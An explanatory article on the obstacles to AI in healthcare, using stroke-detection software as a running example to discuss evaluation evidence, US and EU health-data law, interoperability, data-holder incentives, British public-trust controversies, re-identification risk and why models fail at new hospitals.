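# Obstacles to AI in healthcare: data sharing, regulation, money, and the fit with clinicians, patients and families

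## What does it take to get an AI system into patient care?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that performs a medical task and has been trained on examples rather than programmed with hand-written rules. Predictive AI outputs a risk or a classification, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Generative AI produces text, images or speech in response to open-ended input. It includes ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and the chatbots that patients ask about their symptoms and test results. Clinical decision support is an older and looser label for any software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice, whether or not it uses AI.

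In 2016, Stone, Brooks and colleagues wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that AI could improve the health of millions of people within years, but only if it won the trust of doctors, nurses and patients and if policy, regulatory and commercial obstacles were removed. The report was the first from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project in which panels of researchers assess the field. It also cited outdated rules and incentives, the difficulty of using health data, and software that clinicians found awkward to work with. Ten years later that is still a fair list, but the panel did not rank the obstacles, and ranking them requires some understanding of how a product gets from an idea to use in patient care.

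### From hospital records to a bedside

Suppose a small company wants to build a model that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is a large one, a specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube threaded up to it, which is called thrombectomy. Every 20 minutes of delay cuts the chance of a full recovery by about 1%, according to *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), a press release from NHS England, the body that runs England's public health service. Yet nearly three-quarters of English stroke patients go first to their nearest hospital that can give clot-dissolving drugs, as Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, and most such hospitals have neither specialists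 who remove clots nor experts in reading brain scans. Staff there have to spot the blocked artery, at any hour, and send the patient on.

*Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum*, a 2026 review, lists three existing stroke products, Brainomix e-Stroke, RAPID and Viz.ai. Each processes a scan within minutes and returns measurements that help a doctor decide on treatment or transfer.

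To build its own, the company needs thousands of scans, each labelled to show whether the patient had a blocked artery, and it owns none. Hospitals hold the scans in their imaging archives. The notes that would supply the labels are in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that hospitals use to keep patients' records and clinicians use to order and document care. Training a model on this data is secondary use, meaning use for something other than the patient's own care, and the law attaches conditions to it. The hospital will probably insist on de-identification, which means removing or altering details so that people cannot readily recognise the patient. Even researchers evaluating a product for the public health service need permissions of this sort. Nagaratnam and colleagues needed an independent review group's approval to get data from the national stroke audit, which collects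 records without patients' explicit consent under a special legal approval.

The model turns each scan into a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until scans with blocked arteries get high scores. The company then picks a threshold above which the software raises a flag. A low threshold catches more strokes but also produces more false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 100 scans show a blocked large artery, and the model catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the rest (its specificity). For every 100 scans, it will raise nine correct flags and nine false ones, so half the alerts will be wrong even though both percentages sound excellent.

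The company then has to test the software on patients from institutions that supplied none of the training data, which is called external validation. Hospitals have different scanners and patients, so a good score on scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data does little to show that the software will work elsewhere. The company also has to find out whether doctors read scans better with the software than without it. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, a study of Brainomix software, 21 clinicians from the National Health Service (NHS) read 20 cases once with the software's output and once without it, in sessions more than two weeks apart. With the software, they found blocked arteries more accurately, faster and with more confidence, though their diagnoses did not differ significantly. The results are encouraging, but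 the study used only 20 scans, and half of them showed a blocked large artery, a far higher share than a hospital sees on an ordinary day.

Because the product helps to diagnose disease, the law treats it as a medical device, and a regulator must authorise it before the company can sell it. Many companies have got this far. The *State of Clinical AI Report* (2026), from the clinical AI research network ARISE, counts more than 1,200 AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared.

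Once an AI system is authorised for sale, a hospital still has to want it and find the money to buy it. In England, public money did much to get stroke software into hospitals. An NHS award funded the evaluation by Nagaratnam and colleagues, and by the summer of 2024 the NHS had put AI decision support into every stroke centre in the country. An American hospital would weigh the same purchase against nurses' pay or a new scanner, and much of the saving from a prevented disability might go to someone else, such as an insurer or the patient's family.

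Then someone has to install it. Scans must reach the software in the right format, and the result must appear where a busy doctor will see it, which often means inside the EHR. That gives the EHR's maker a good deal of influence. In AI100's *The Clinical Setting*, a chapter of the 2016 report, the Stanford panel complained that a few companies controlled the EHR market and that physicians routinely dismissed the pop-ups on their screens. The market still matters. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* relays a US government report on 2024, when 90% of hospitals with the leading vendor's EHR used predictive AI integrated into it, against 50% of hospitals with other systems. (Some of that gap may reflect size and wealth, since hospitals that belong to larger groups were also far likelier to use predictive AI than independent ones, 86% against 37%.)

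Clinicians do not always use a system once it is installed. All 26 hospitals that Nagaratnam and colleagues followed had the Brainomix software running by 2022, yet clinicians used it for only 53.6% of the stroke patients who came in afterwards. Nobody recorded why, but the researchers suggest that at some hospitals a doctor had to send the scan to the software by hand, and that some doctors did not know the product well or felt sure enough of their own reading. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. For example, doctors who rely on the software's flags may stop looking at the scans themselves.

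What the software did for patients is harder to pin down than the headlines suggest. NHS England announced that thrombectomy rates had doubled at the hospitals with the software, and so they had, from 2.3% of stroke patients to 4.6%. At the other 81 English hospitals the rate rose as well, from 1.6% to 2.6%. Had the 26 hospitals merely kept pace with that growth, they would have reached about 3.7%. This leaves a little under one percentage point for the software, together with anything else that set those hospitals apart. (The true effect could be larger, because 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had some AI stroke software of their own by the end.)

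Within the 26 hospitals, patients whose doctors used the software left for a specialist centre after a median of 128 minutes, against 192 for the others. They were also more likely to get a thrombectomy. But these patients had more severe strokes and had been fitter beforehand, so doctors would already have had them in mind for the procedure. When Nagaratnam and colleagues reweighted the two groups to make them more alike, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of thrombectomy with and without the software, fell from 1.57 to 1.29. A slightly higher share of patients in the software group had recovered well by discharge (47.1% against 45.6%), and the same share of each group died in hospital. Several of the paper's co-authors work for Brainomix, but investigators independent of the company ran the analyses.

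Studies elsewhere found roughly similar results, but the effects were smaller or less consistent. In *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, a Swedish study of 970 thrombectomy patients, the median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to about 35 after the Brainomix software was introduced. *CATalyze-AI*, a before-and-after study of a different product at two hospitals, found no change in its main outcome, the time from arrival to the transfer request, though some later steps got faster. Specialists were already advising those two hospitals remotely, so the software may have had less to add.

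NHS England describes the case of Jean Hines, aged 83, who was in an ambulance to Oxford 25 minutes after reaching her local emergency department. She had her thrombectomy and recovered well physically, though she found the aftermath "mentally very difficult". Nobody can say how she would have fared without the software. A carer (a relative or friend who looks after a patient unpaid) would mostly want to know how patients are doing months later, but Nagaratnam and colleagues had six-month disability scores for just 22.6% of patients. Nationally, only 34.5% of patients admitted in 2024/25 had a six-month assessment, according to Iordache, Segilola and colleagues (2026) in *Atlas of Variation Report 2026*, the national stroke audit's survey of regional differences.

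### Other systems take other routes

The relative importance of these stages is different for an ambient scribe. It drafts notes and doesn't diagnose, so device law is usually less of a concern. Hospitals buy scribes mainly to reduce clinicians' typing, but it is unclear whether they do. *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), from PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, found early signs that scribes eased burnout but mixed feedback on whether they saved time.

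Patients can use a chatbot without a hospital buying or installing it, and their doctors may never learn of it. In a survey by the medical publisher and software vendor Wolters Kluwer, *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 54% of patients used AI to research side effects and 44% to learn about their symptoms, generally with all-purpose products such as Google's Gemini. To benefit, these patients need an answer that is right for them, though the chatbot often lacks their records, and they need to act on it sensibly.

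The difficulty with predictive AI tends to come after the prediction is made, because a warning helps only if a nurse or doctor is free to act on it. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes the evidence for prediction as more consistent than the evidence for diagnostic reasoning. It cites a hospital model that used wearable sensors to predict patients' deterioration 8 to 24 hours before the standard alerts.

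### Adoption and benefit

Medical AI is spreading fast by the usual measure, the share of health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) that use it. The market research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed executives at 120 US health systems and found that 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% in 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*). The share using three or more rose from 30% to 50% (Asser, 2026, *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*). Most of the growth was in documentation and billing, led by ambient scribes.

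The rise is probably real, but the level is less certain. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, describes the same 75% as systems that "have implemented or plan to implement" AI, which is a weaker claim. Eliciting Insights also ran a different 2025 survey with an association of healthcare finance managers, which found use at 88% of 233 health systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. The firm's surveys therefore gave both 59% and 88% for the same year. Having "at least one application" also doesn't mean a health system uses AI widely. Garewal cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% ran it throughout the organisation.

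These percentages measure adoption, meaning that an organisation or clinician uses a system. They don't measure benefit, meaning that patients, carers or clinicians are better off than they would have been without it. Health systems often cannot tell whether their AI brings any benefit. UPMC (2026), a Pittsburgh hospital group, worked with the firm KLAS Research to survey just over two dozen health system leaders, and found wide adoption but significant gaps in how organisations validate AI and measure its success.

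Every stroke centre in England has had AI support since the summer of 2024, but few patients receive thrombectomy, the treatment that the software is meant to speed up. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 3.9% of stroke patients had the procedure in 2023/24, 4.4% in 2024/25 and 4.7% in 2025/26. The national target is 10%, and Iordache, Segilola and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of the Nation Report 2025* that up to 15% of patients may be eligible. They call for more AI imaging, along with thrombectomy centres that open around the clock, more staff, and faster transfers between hospitals.

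### Binding obstacles

The binding obstacle is the one whose removal, with the others left in place, would most increase use or benefit. In a hypothetical example, 80% of promising products obtain the records they need, 50% of those win authorisation, and 20% of the authorised ones come into routine use, so eight in a hundred get through (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08). Removing the last obstacle would let forty through (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), five times as many. Removing the first would let ten through (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), only 1.25 times as many. Removing a stage with pass rate *p* multiplies the number that get through by 1/*p*, so the binding obstacle is the stage with the lowest pass rate.

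The calculation holds only if each stage's pass rate stays the same when another changes, and often it will not. Suppose a government abolishes authorisation, raising that stage's pass rate from 0.5 to 1. Hospitals that relied on the regulator's judgement become more cautious, and the share of products they bring into use falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The result is 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.08, so eight products get through, as before. Later stages can also affect earlier ones. A company that expects no hospital to pay for its product may never ask for records, and the product is then not counted in any stage's pass rate.

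Use and benefit can also move in opposite directions. Suppose instead that hospitals stay as trusting as they were, so that abolishing authorisation doubles the number of products in use from eight to sixteen. If each of the original eight does one unit of good, and each of the eight that the regulator would have stopped does one and a half units of harm, net benefit falls from eight units to minus four even though adoption has doubled.

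The stroke software is a real example of this problem. Clinicians at the 26 English hospitals used it for 53.6% of patients, so using it for everyone would multiply its use by almost 1.9. Thrombectomies would rise by much less if the doctors had mostly been skipping patients who were never candidates for the procedure. Flagging a patient at night also doesn't get them treated if the thrombectomy centre is closed until morning.

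## Why is health data so hard to pool?

The stroke company in the earlier example needs scans from many hospitals, partly because one hospital produces too few positive ones. If a hospital sees 800 suspected strokes a year and 10% involve a blocked large artery, it produces 80 positive scans a year. Collecting 2,000 would take 25 years at one such hospital, or one year at 25 of them. Pooled data also covers more scanners and more kinds of patient. When the US health department brought together more than 70 experts in 2019, *Sharing and Utilizing Health Data for AI Applications* (Center for Open Data Enterprise, 2019) listed limited access to data first among the difficulties, ahead of poor data quality and unsettled governance questions.

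Four obstacles make health data hard to pool: the law, the technical format of the records, the interests of the organisations that hold them, and the public's limited trust in those organisations. Solving one does little to solve the others. For example, two hospitals can store blood test results in the same format but have no legal permission to share them, or have permission but see no advantage in sharing.

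### What American law permits

The main US rules come from the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). They protect health information that identifies a person, or reasonably could, and is held by a healthcare provider, an insurer, a claims-processing firm or one of their contractors. A hospital may use such records for treatment, payment and running its own services without asking the patient. For research, it needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. It needs neither to share a "limited data set", stripped of the most direct identifiers, with a researcher who signs a data use agreement. It generally cannot sell identifiable records unless each patient agrees.

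De-identified records fall outside these rules. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify them. Under one, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs and every part of a date except the year. It may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages over 89 must be grouped as "90 or older". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

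Safe Harbor is cheap and predictable, but it destroys information by reducing dates to the year. Nobody can then see that a model's errors began the month a hospital replaced its scanner. Images pose another problem because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from some head scans.

The other route, Expert Determination, can preserve more of the data. A person with statistical expertise must conclude and document that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even if the recipient combines the records with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical threshold, so the outcome depends a good deal on the expert and on who will receive the data.

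HHS acknowledges that both de-identification methods leave some risk, but the Privacy Rule places no limits on the use or disclosure of the resulting data. Hospitals and data companies may sell it because the ban on sales covers only protected health information, and de-identified records no longer count as that. The hospital need not make the buyer sign a data use agreement, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. A contractor such as an EHR vendor can de-identify a hospital's records only if its contract with the hospital allows it, so whether patients' records are sold can depend on a clause that few of them will ever see.

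Federal privacy law is therefore a smaller obstacle for the stroke company than its reputation suggests. Hospitals have a legal way to supply the scans, but HIPAA doesn't require them to.

### The European approach: prohibition, exceptions and permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, public health, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and proper safeguards. An organisation also needs one of the legal grounds required for processing any personal data. Member states can add conditions for health data, so a study across five countries may have to satisfy five versions of the rules. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical and research societies, complains of overlapping frameworks and uneven implementation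 of the GDPR. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and a separate duty of medical confidentiality applies there.

HIPAA and the GDPR treat coded records very differently. A hospital pseudonymises its records when it replaces names with codes and keeps the key. HIPAA allows a hospital to attach such a code to de-identified records if it does not derive the code from information about the patient and does not share the key. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised records usually remain personal data, so all the duties that come with personal data still apply.

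The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is the EU's attempt to make secondary use easier without dropping those protections. According to SPMS (2025), Portugal's state agency for digital health, the regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, and the European Commission has until March 2027 to settle much of the technical detail. Secondary use starts in March 2029 for most kinds of data and in March 2031 for some others, including genetic data. A final milestone in March 2035 concerns the connection of countries outside the EU.

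Suppose the stroke company wants European scans in 2030. By then, hospitals, which the regulation calls "data holders", will have had to publish descriptions of their datasets. The company searches these descriptions, then applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. Any person or company established in the European Economic Area can apply, according to KEI, a non-profit that works on access to knowledge (KEI, 2026). An American company without a European establishment can apply only if the United States offers EU applicants reciprocal access or has joined the EU's exchange network.

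The access body then examines the purpose. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, says in its *Feedback to Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the regulation allows the training and testing of algorithms only as part of scientific research related to health or care. Lawmakers considered making AI training a separate permitted purpose but dropped the idea. The regulation also forbids uses such as setting a person's insurance terms or targeting advertisements.

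If the company gets its permit, the access body obtains the scans from the hospitals and prepares them. The company pays a fee and works on the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it can remove results but no personal data. Anonymised data is the default, and the company must justify any need for pseudonymised records. A hospital cannot simply decline to take part, because the EHDS transfers to a public authority much of the decision that American law leaves to whoever holds the data.

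*The European Health Data Space* (de Barros, 2024) explains that patients can opt out at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But a 2024 compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, let countries override the opt-out for certain public purposes and for important research by public bodies, including research those bodies commission from others. The stroke company could not use that exception on its own behalf, but it might be able to if a health ministry hired it.

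A developer who needs records in December 2026 still has to rely on national schemes or contracts with individual hospitals. No one knows how quickly the access bodies will work or what they will charge.

### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The EU is also debating changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *EU Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the international law firm Sidley, describes the proposals that matter to makers of medical technology. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that lacked means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. Research could qualify as scientific even if it served commercial interests. Developers could process personal data for AI without consent, on the legal ground of "legitimate interest". They could also process some health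 data incidentally if they applied safeguards.

The change to the definition would matter most to the stroke company. If a hospital sent it coded (pseudonymised) scans and kept the key, the scans might count as personal data for the hospital but not for the company. Sidley's lawyers expect the change to give the industry more certainty, and point to a recent ruling by the EU's highest court that pseudonymised data is not always personal data.

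CPME objects that the test is subjective, because whether the law applies would depend on each organisation's ability to identify people. A company that cannot identify anyone today may be able to next year if it buys another dataset. CPME also argues that a general "legitimate interest" ground for AI would undercut the EHDS, which governments negotiated on the understanding that access to health records would carry strict conditions. Its president, Ole Johan Bakke, said in CPME's *Weakening of GDPR risks confidentiality and patient data* (2026) that the changes "go far beyond a targeted technical modification of the GDPR". By September 2026, CPME's page of policy papers, *Data*, listed a joint statement in which organisations for patients, consumers, nurses, pharmacists and hospitals also asked lawmakers to protect patient data.

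The device industry worries that governments will scale back the reform. In May its trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), joined other business groups in urging them to preserve the proposal's ambition, including its "targeted GDPR clarifications". It had little success on the main point, the definition of personal data. In October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But they accepted the use of sensitive data in AI development, with extra safeguards, and a principle-based definition of scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

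Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, so the law has not changed. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaigning website. The uncertainty may itself be a problem for companies planning to buy data.

### The same blood test in two hospitals

Permission to combine records does not make them combinable. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, and a high level in the blood can indicate kidney damage. Two hospitals might record the same patient's result like this:

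| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Name of test | CREAT | Creatinine, serum |
| Result | 1.2 | 106 |
| Unit | mg/dL | µmol/L |
| Time recorded | When the nurse drew the blood | When the laboratory reported |

The two results are equal, because 1 mg/dL of creatinine is 88.4 µmol/L. Software that ignored the units would show the patient's creatinine as almost 90 times as high in Hospital B, an error most people would catch. The difference in times is harder to notice and could do more damage, since a model that predicts kidney failure might be trained as if a result were available several hours before any clinician could have seen it.

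Interoperability means that different record systems can exchange data and interpret it in the same way. The leading standard for it is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), from the standards organisation HL7. FHIR gives each kind of information a fixed structure. A blood test, for example, becomes an "Observation" with labelled fields for the patient, test, value, unit and time, so programmers no longer have to work out where each hospital keeps its units. Other systems can request the Observation over the internet in a standard way.

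FHIR does less to standardize what hospitals put in those places. The basic standard permits local test codes, which someone has to map to a shared vocabulary such as LOINC, a catalogue of laboratory tests and other measurements. Even LOINC has different codes for creatinine by mass and by number of molecules, so two correctly coded results may still need matching. Laboratories also use different chemical methods, which can give slightly different results for the same blood. Much of what a developer needs, such as why a doctor decided against a procedure, exists only in free text.

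More structure would not necessarily capture that reasoning. In February 2026, CPME warned in comments on technical guidelines for European EHRs that finer structure can create "the appearance of precision" without reducing clinical uncertainty, and that it adds to doctors' work. Cleaner training data would often have to come from the same clinicians whose typing AI is supposed to reduce.

### Exchange for care and exchange for training

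The United States has made more progress in exchanging individual patients' records than in pooling them. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a federally backed network of networks that began operating in December 2023. A hospital joins through one of several approved networks, which have all accepted the same contract. When a patient arrives from another state, the hospital requests the records through its own network, which passes the request to the others. By early 2026, the US government reported that nearly 500 million records had been exchanged.

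That volume is useful for care, but it does not create a training set. The framework lets participants exchange records for treatment, payment, healthcare operations, public health, decisions on government benefits, and patients' access to their own records. Training a commercial model is not a listed purpose, and queries are about named individuals.

The information-blocking rules have a similar gap. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits practices that are likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception applies. EHR developers and exchange networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments. The rules should stop a vendor from charging a hospital unreasonable fees to send a patient's record elsewhere. They do not entitle the stroke company to a hospital's archive,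 because privacy law still governs identifiable records and the rules do not cover de-identified ones. An American hospital can therefore refuse to share a de-identified collection without violating HIPAA or the ban on information blocking.

### Why a holder might keep its records

A hospital often has reasons not to share its data. Suppose 20 hospitals could each put one unit of effort into preparing their scans for a shared collection. Each contribution would improve the software at all 20 hospitals, a benefit worth 0.2 units to each. The total benefit would be 4 units (20 × 0.2), four times the effort required. But the hospital that contributed would receive only 0.2 units, a net loss of 0.8. If every hospital reasons this way, none contributes, though all would be better off if all did.

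Hospitals have further reasons not to share data. If a recipient leaks the data, newspapers will name the hospital. Patients can also move to a competitor more easily when their records are easy to transfer. EHR vendors have a similar concern, since a hospital that can take its data elsewhere can switch vendors more easily. Commercial rivals fear compulsory sharing for the same reason. During negotiations over the EHDS, Citeline's *EU Health Data Law Would Make It ‘Easy’ To Scrape Competitors’ Databases* reported that the technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE had warned of conflicts with intellectual property and excessive demands for data transfer.

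It is hard to tell whether a company is refusing to share records to protect patients or to protect its market, because the same refusal can do both. In 2024 Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, stopped answering some record requests that came through Particle Health, saying that some of Particle's customers were not really requesting them for treatment. Particle sued, alleging that Epic was using its power over records to suppress a competitor.

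Licensing gives data holders a reason to share by letting them keep some of the value. In a typical deal, the hospital or a contractor de-identifies the records, and the developer gets a licence to use them for stated purposes over a fixed period. The contract usually forbids the developer to identify patients or pass the data on, even where HIPAA doesn't require this. In return, the hospital may receive a fee, shares in the developer, or free use of the finished product.

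These deals can also make pooling harder. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, gave the start-up Paige.AI exclusive rights to its archive of about 25 million tissue slides and took a stake in the company. The exclusivity made the slides more valuable to Paige.AI but kept its rivals from using them. Some of the hospital's pathologists objected after the arrangement became public in 2018.

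The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google several years of patient records in return for a licence to use the resulting models. The records had no names but included dates of treatment and some free-text notes. A former patient sued in 2019, arguing that Google could combine the dates with location data from phones to identify patients. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because he could not show that Google had tried to identify him or that he had suffered harm. Without such evidence, American patients who object to a deal like this have little recourse.

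A vendor can also pool data among its own customers. Epic's Cosmos database combines de-identified records from hospitals that use its software, and in 2025 Epic and its research partners trained models on the records of 118 million patients. Pooling on this scale is possible when one company already controls the format, the contracts and the software. But it also strengthens Epic's position with hospitals, which already find it hard to switch to another vendor.

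### Trust: four British cases

England has an unusual advantage for medical AI because a single public health service holds records on almost everyone. But it has repeatedly struggled to use those records, in the best-known cases because it lacked public or professional agreement.

NHS England's care.data programme was intended to copy coded information from family doctors' records into a national database and link it to hospital data. In January 2014, NHS England sent a leaflet about the programme to households across the country. Many people took it for junk mail, and in a BBC poll fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Doctors, campaigners and newspapers asked which companies would get the data and how patients could refuse. NHS England paused the programme in February 2014, and the government closed it in July 2016 after a review by the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott.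 A national opt-out followed in 2018. When the health service tried again to collect family doctors' records in 2021, more than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government postponed that scheme too.

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warned clinicians of acute kidney injury, largely on the basis of creatinine results. Streams used a fixed NHS formula rather than AI. The trust argued that the testing was part of direct care, for which it could assume patients' consent. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law because it had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected their records to be used to test an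 app. The ICO imposed no fine and let the trust keep using Streams, but required it to assess the privacy risks properly and commission an audit.

Objections to how health records are used can hold up a project even when the records are de-identified and stored securely. Researchers were training Foresight, a generative model, to predict future medical events from de-identified records of some 57 million people in England. The records stayed inside NHS England's secure system, but some had come from family doctors during the pandemic for research on Covid-19. In 2025 the doctors' representatives said that nobody had consulted them about training an AI model, and NHS England paused the project while it examined their concerns.

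UK Biobank differs from the other three because its 500,000 participants volunteered. The charity has supplied their de-identified data to researchers since 2012, at first as downloads. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that some researchers had accidentally published participants' data along with their computer code. The chief executive responded in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026), telling participants that there had been no hack or data breach and no cause for concern, although the charity had first found such an exposure in 2022.

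A month later an anonymous researcher alerted UK Biobank to data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. The charity's staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned it, according to its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered help with analysis or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those described data on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. The charity traced these three listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases the hospitals said that someone outside the approved project had used a colleague's login and exported the data.

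By then most researchers had to work on UK Biobank's cloud platform, and their contracts forbade them to remove participants' records. They could still download their results, however, and nobody checked those files for hidden participant records. UK Biobank banned the institutions and investigators involved and suspended the platform for everyone until it could check downloads. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, took the listings down. The committee believes nobody bought the data, but says it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little chance to verify them. Its contractor did obtain one dataset that appeared to contain genuine participant records.

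### How someone can identify a record without a name

Whether the listings endangered anyone depends on whether someone could re-identify the de-identified records, meaning work out whose they are. Suppose a database holds *N* people and an acquaintance knows several facts about one of them. If the share of people who match each fact is *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the facts are independent, the expected number of matching records is about *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ⋯.

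Among 500,000 people whose births are spread evenly over 30 years, half share a given person's sex and 1 in 360 share their month and year of birth, so about 694 match on both. If 1 in 1,000 people had a particular operation in a particular month, only about 0.7 other people would be expected to match on that too. If the person also broke a wrist in a known year, as 1 in 50 people did, that number falls to about 0.014. The person's record is therefore almost certainly unique, and anyone who finds it can read everything else in it.

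medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), from a British privacy campaign, makes the same argument in blunter terms: de-identification hides strangers, but anyone who knows something about a person can "read off the rest of their health record". Collins says that identification would require specific matching information from another source. The two descriptions are compatible. The Guardian did it with details that one participant had volunteered, and Collins does not regard that as a failure because she had supplied them. An abusive former partner might know the same details without her help.

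Collins also says that in 14 years the charity has found no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who secretly found a neighbour's record would have no reason to report it. The UK Biobank committee was more cautious, finding "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the subject. It recommended a joint study with other research databases that would consider newer AI models. Until someone does that study, the size of the risk is uncertain, and it probably differs greatly between a 30-year history of diagnoses and a single brain scan.

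### Consent, opt-out and public interest

Explicit consent gives people the most control, but those who agree may not resemble those who don't. UK Biobank invited about 9 million people, and roughly 1 in 18 joined. They were healthier and better off than the general population, so a model trained only on their data could misjudge the risks of everyone else. Asking all of a hospital's past stroke patients for consent would also be slow, and some have died or can no longer communicate.

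An opt-out keeps most records in the collection, and a developer loses little if 5% of people leave at random. But if 30% of one ethnic or religious group leave because they distrust the authorities, the model will have less information about people for whom medical software may already work poorly. An opt-out also depends on people knowing about it, and care.data failed to make its opt-out widely known.

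A public-interest model permits some uses of data regardless of individual wishes, usually after an independent body has approved them. It produces the most complete data, which matters for rare diseases and for checking whether a product works equally well in different groups. But people must trust the deciding body more than under the other two models. Overriding refusals is easier to justify for an epidemic than for a company's ordinary product development. For that kind of development, an opt-out with independent review of each purpose seems the best of the three models, provided people hear about it and officials honour it.

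The public is less hostile to companies using health data than the British cases might suggest. In a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, 61% of British respondents would rather let commercial organisations use health data for research than lose the benefits, but 17% rejected commercial access under any circumstances. People wanted a public benefit and were especially wary of insurers and marketing.

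Individual withdrawals have so far removed less data than institutional decisions. UK Biobank reported few requests to leave in the weeks after the listings, but it shut out researchers everywhere when it suspended the platform. The government closed care.data for the whole country, and NHS England paused Foresight regardless of individual patients' views. CPME (2026) calls trust one of the main barriers to deploying AI in healthcare and says recent policy volatility has not helped.

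Hospitals can also lose that trust without involving an AI company. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) cites more than 300 reports of unauthorised access to records made by health organisations since January, including cases of staff looking up people they knew. The regulator's chief executive wrote to over 200 health service leaders in November to ask for their personal assurance that their safeguards worked.

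## Can good medical AI be built without pooling records?

Good medical AI can often be built without pooling records, but hardly ever without access to some hospital's records. A developer can leave the records where they are and send the model to each hospital, work inside a computer system that the data holder controls, train on artificial patient records, or start from a general language model trained on little hospital data. These approaches all avoid some of the legal and commercial trouble of pooling records. Whether they are good enough depends on how much worse a model performs when it learns from too few hospitals.

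### Why a model can fail at the next hospital

A model can fail at a new hospital because the patients and scanners are different. Staff may also code illness differently, so that one hospital records pneumonia as soon as a doctor suspects it and another only after a test confirms it. The model may also have learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease.

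Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how badly a shortcut can mislead. They trained neural networks to find pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

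Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that looked only at the hospital would have scored 0.861. A network could easily learn that rule, since one trained to identify an X-ray's hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two. Among Mount Sinai patients alone, the jointly trained network scored 0.805, almost the same as a network trained only at Mount Sinai (0.802), so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart.

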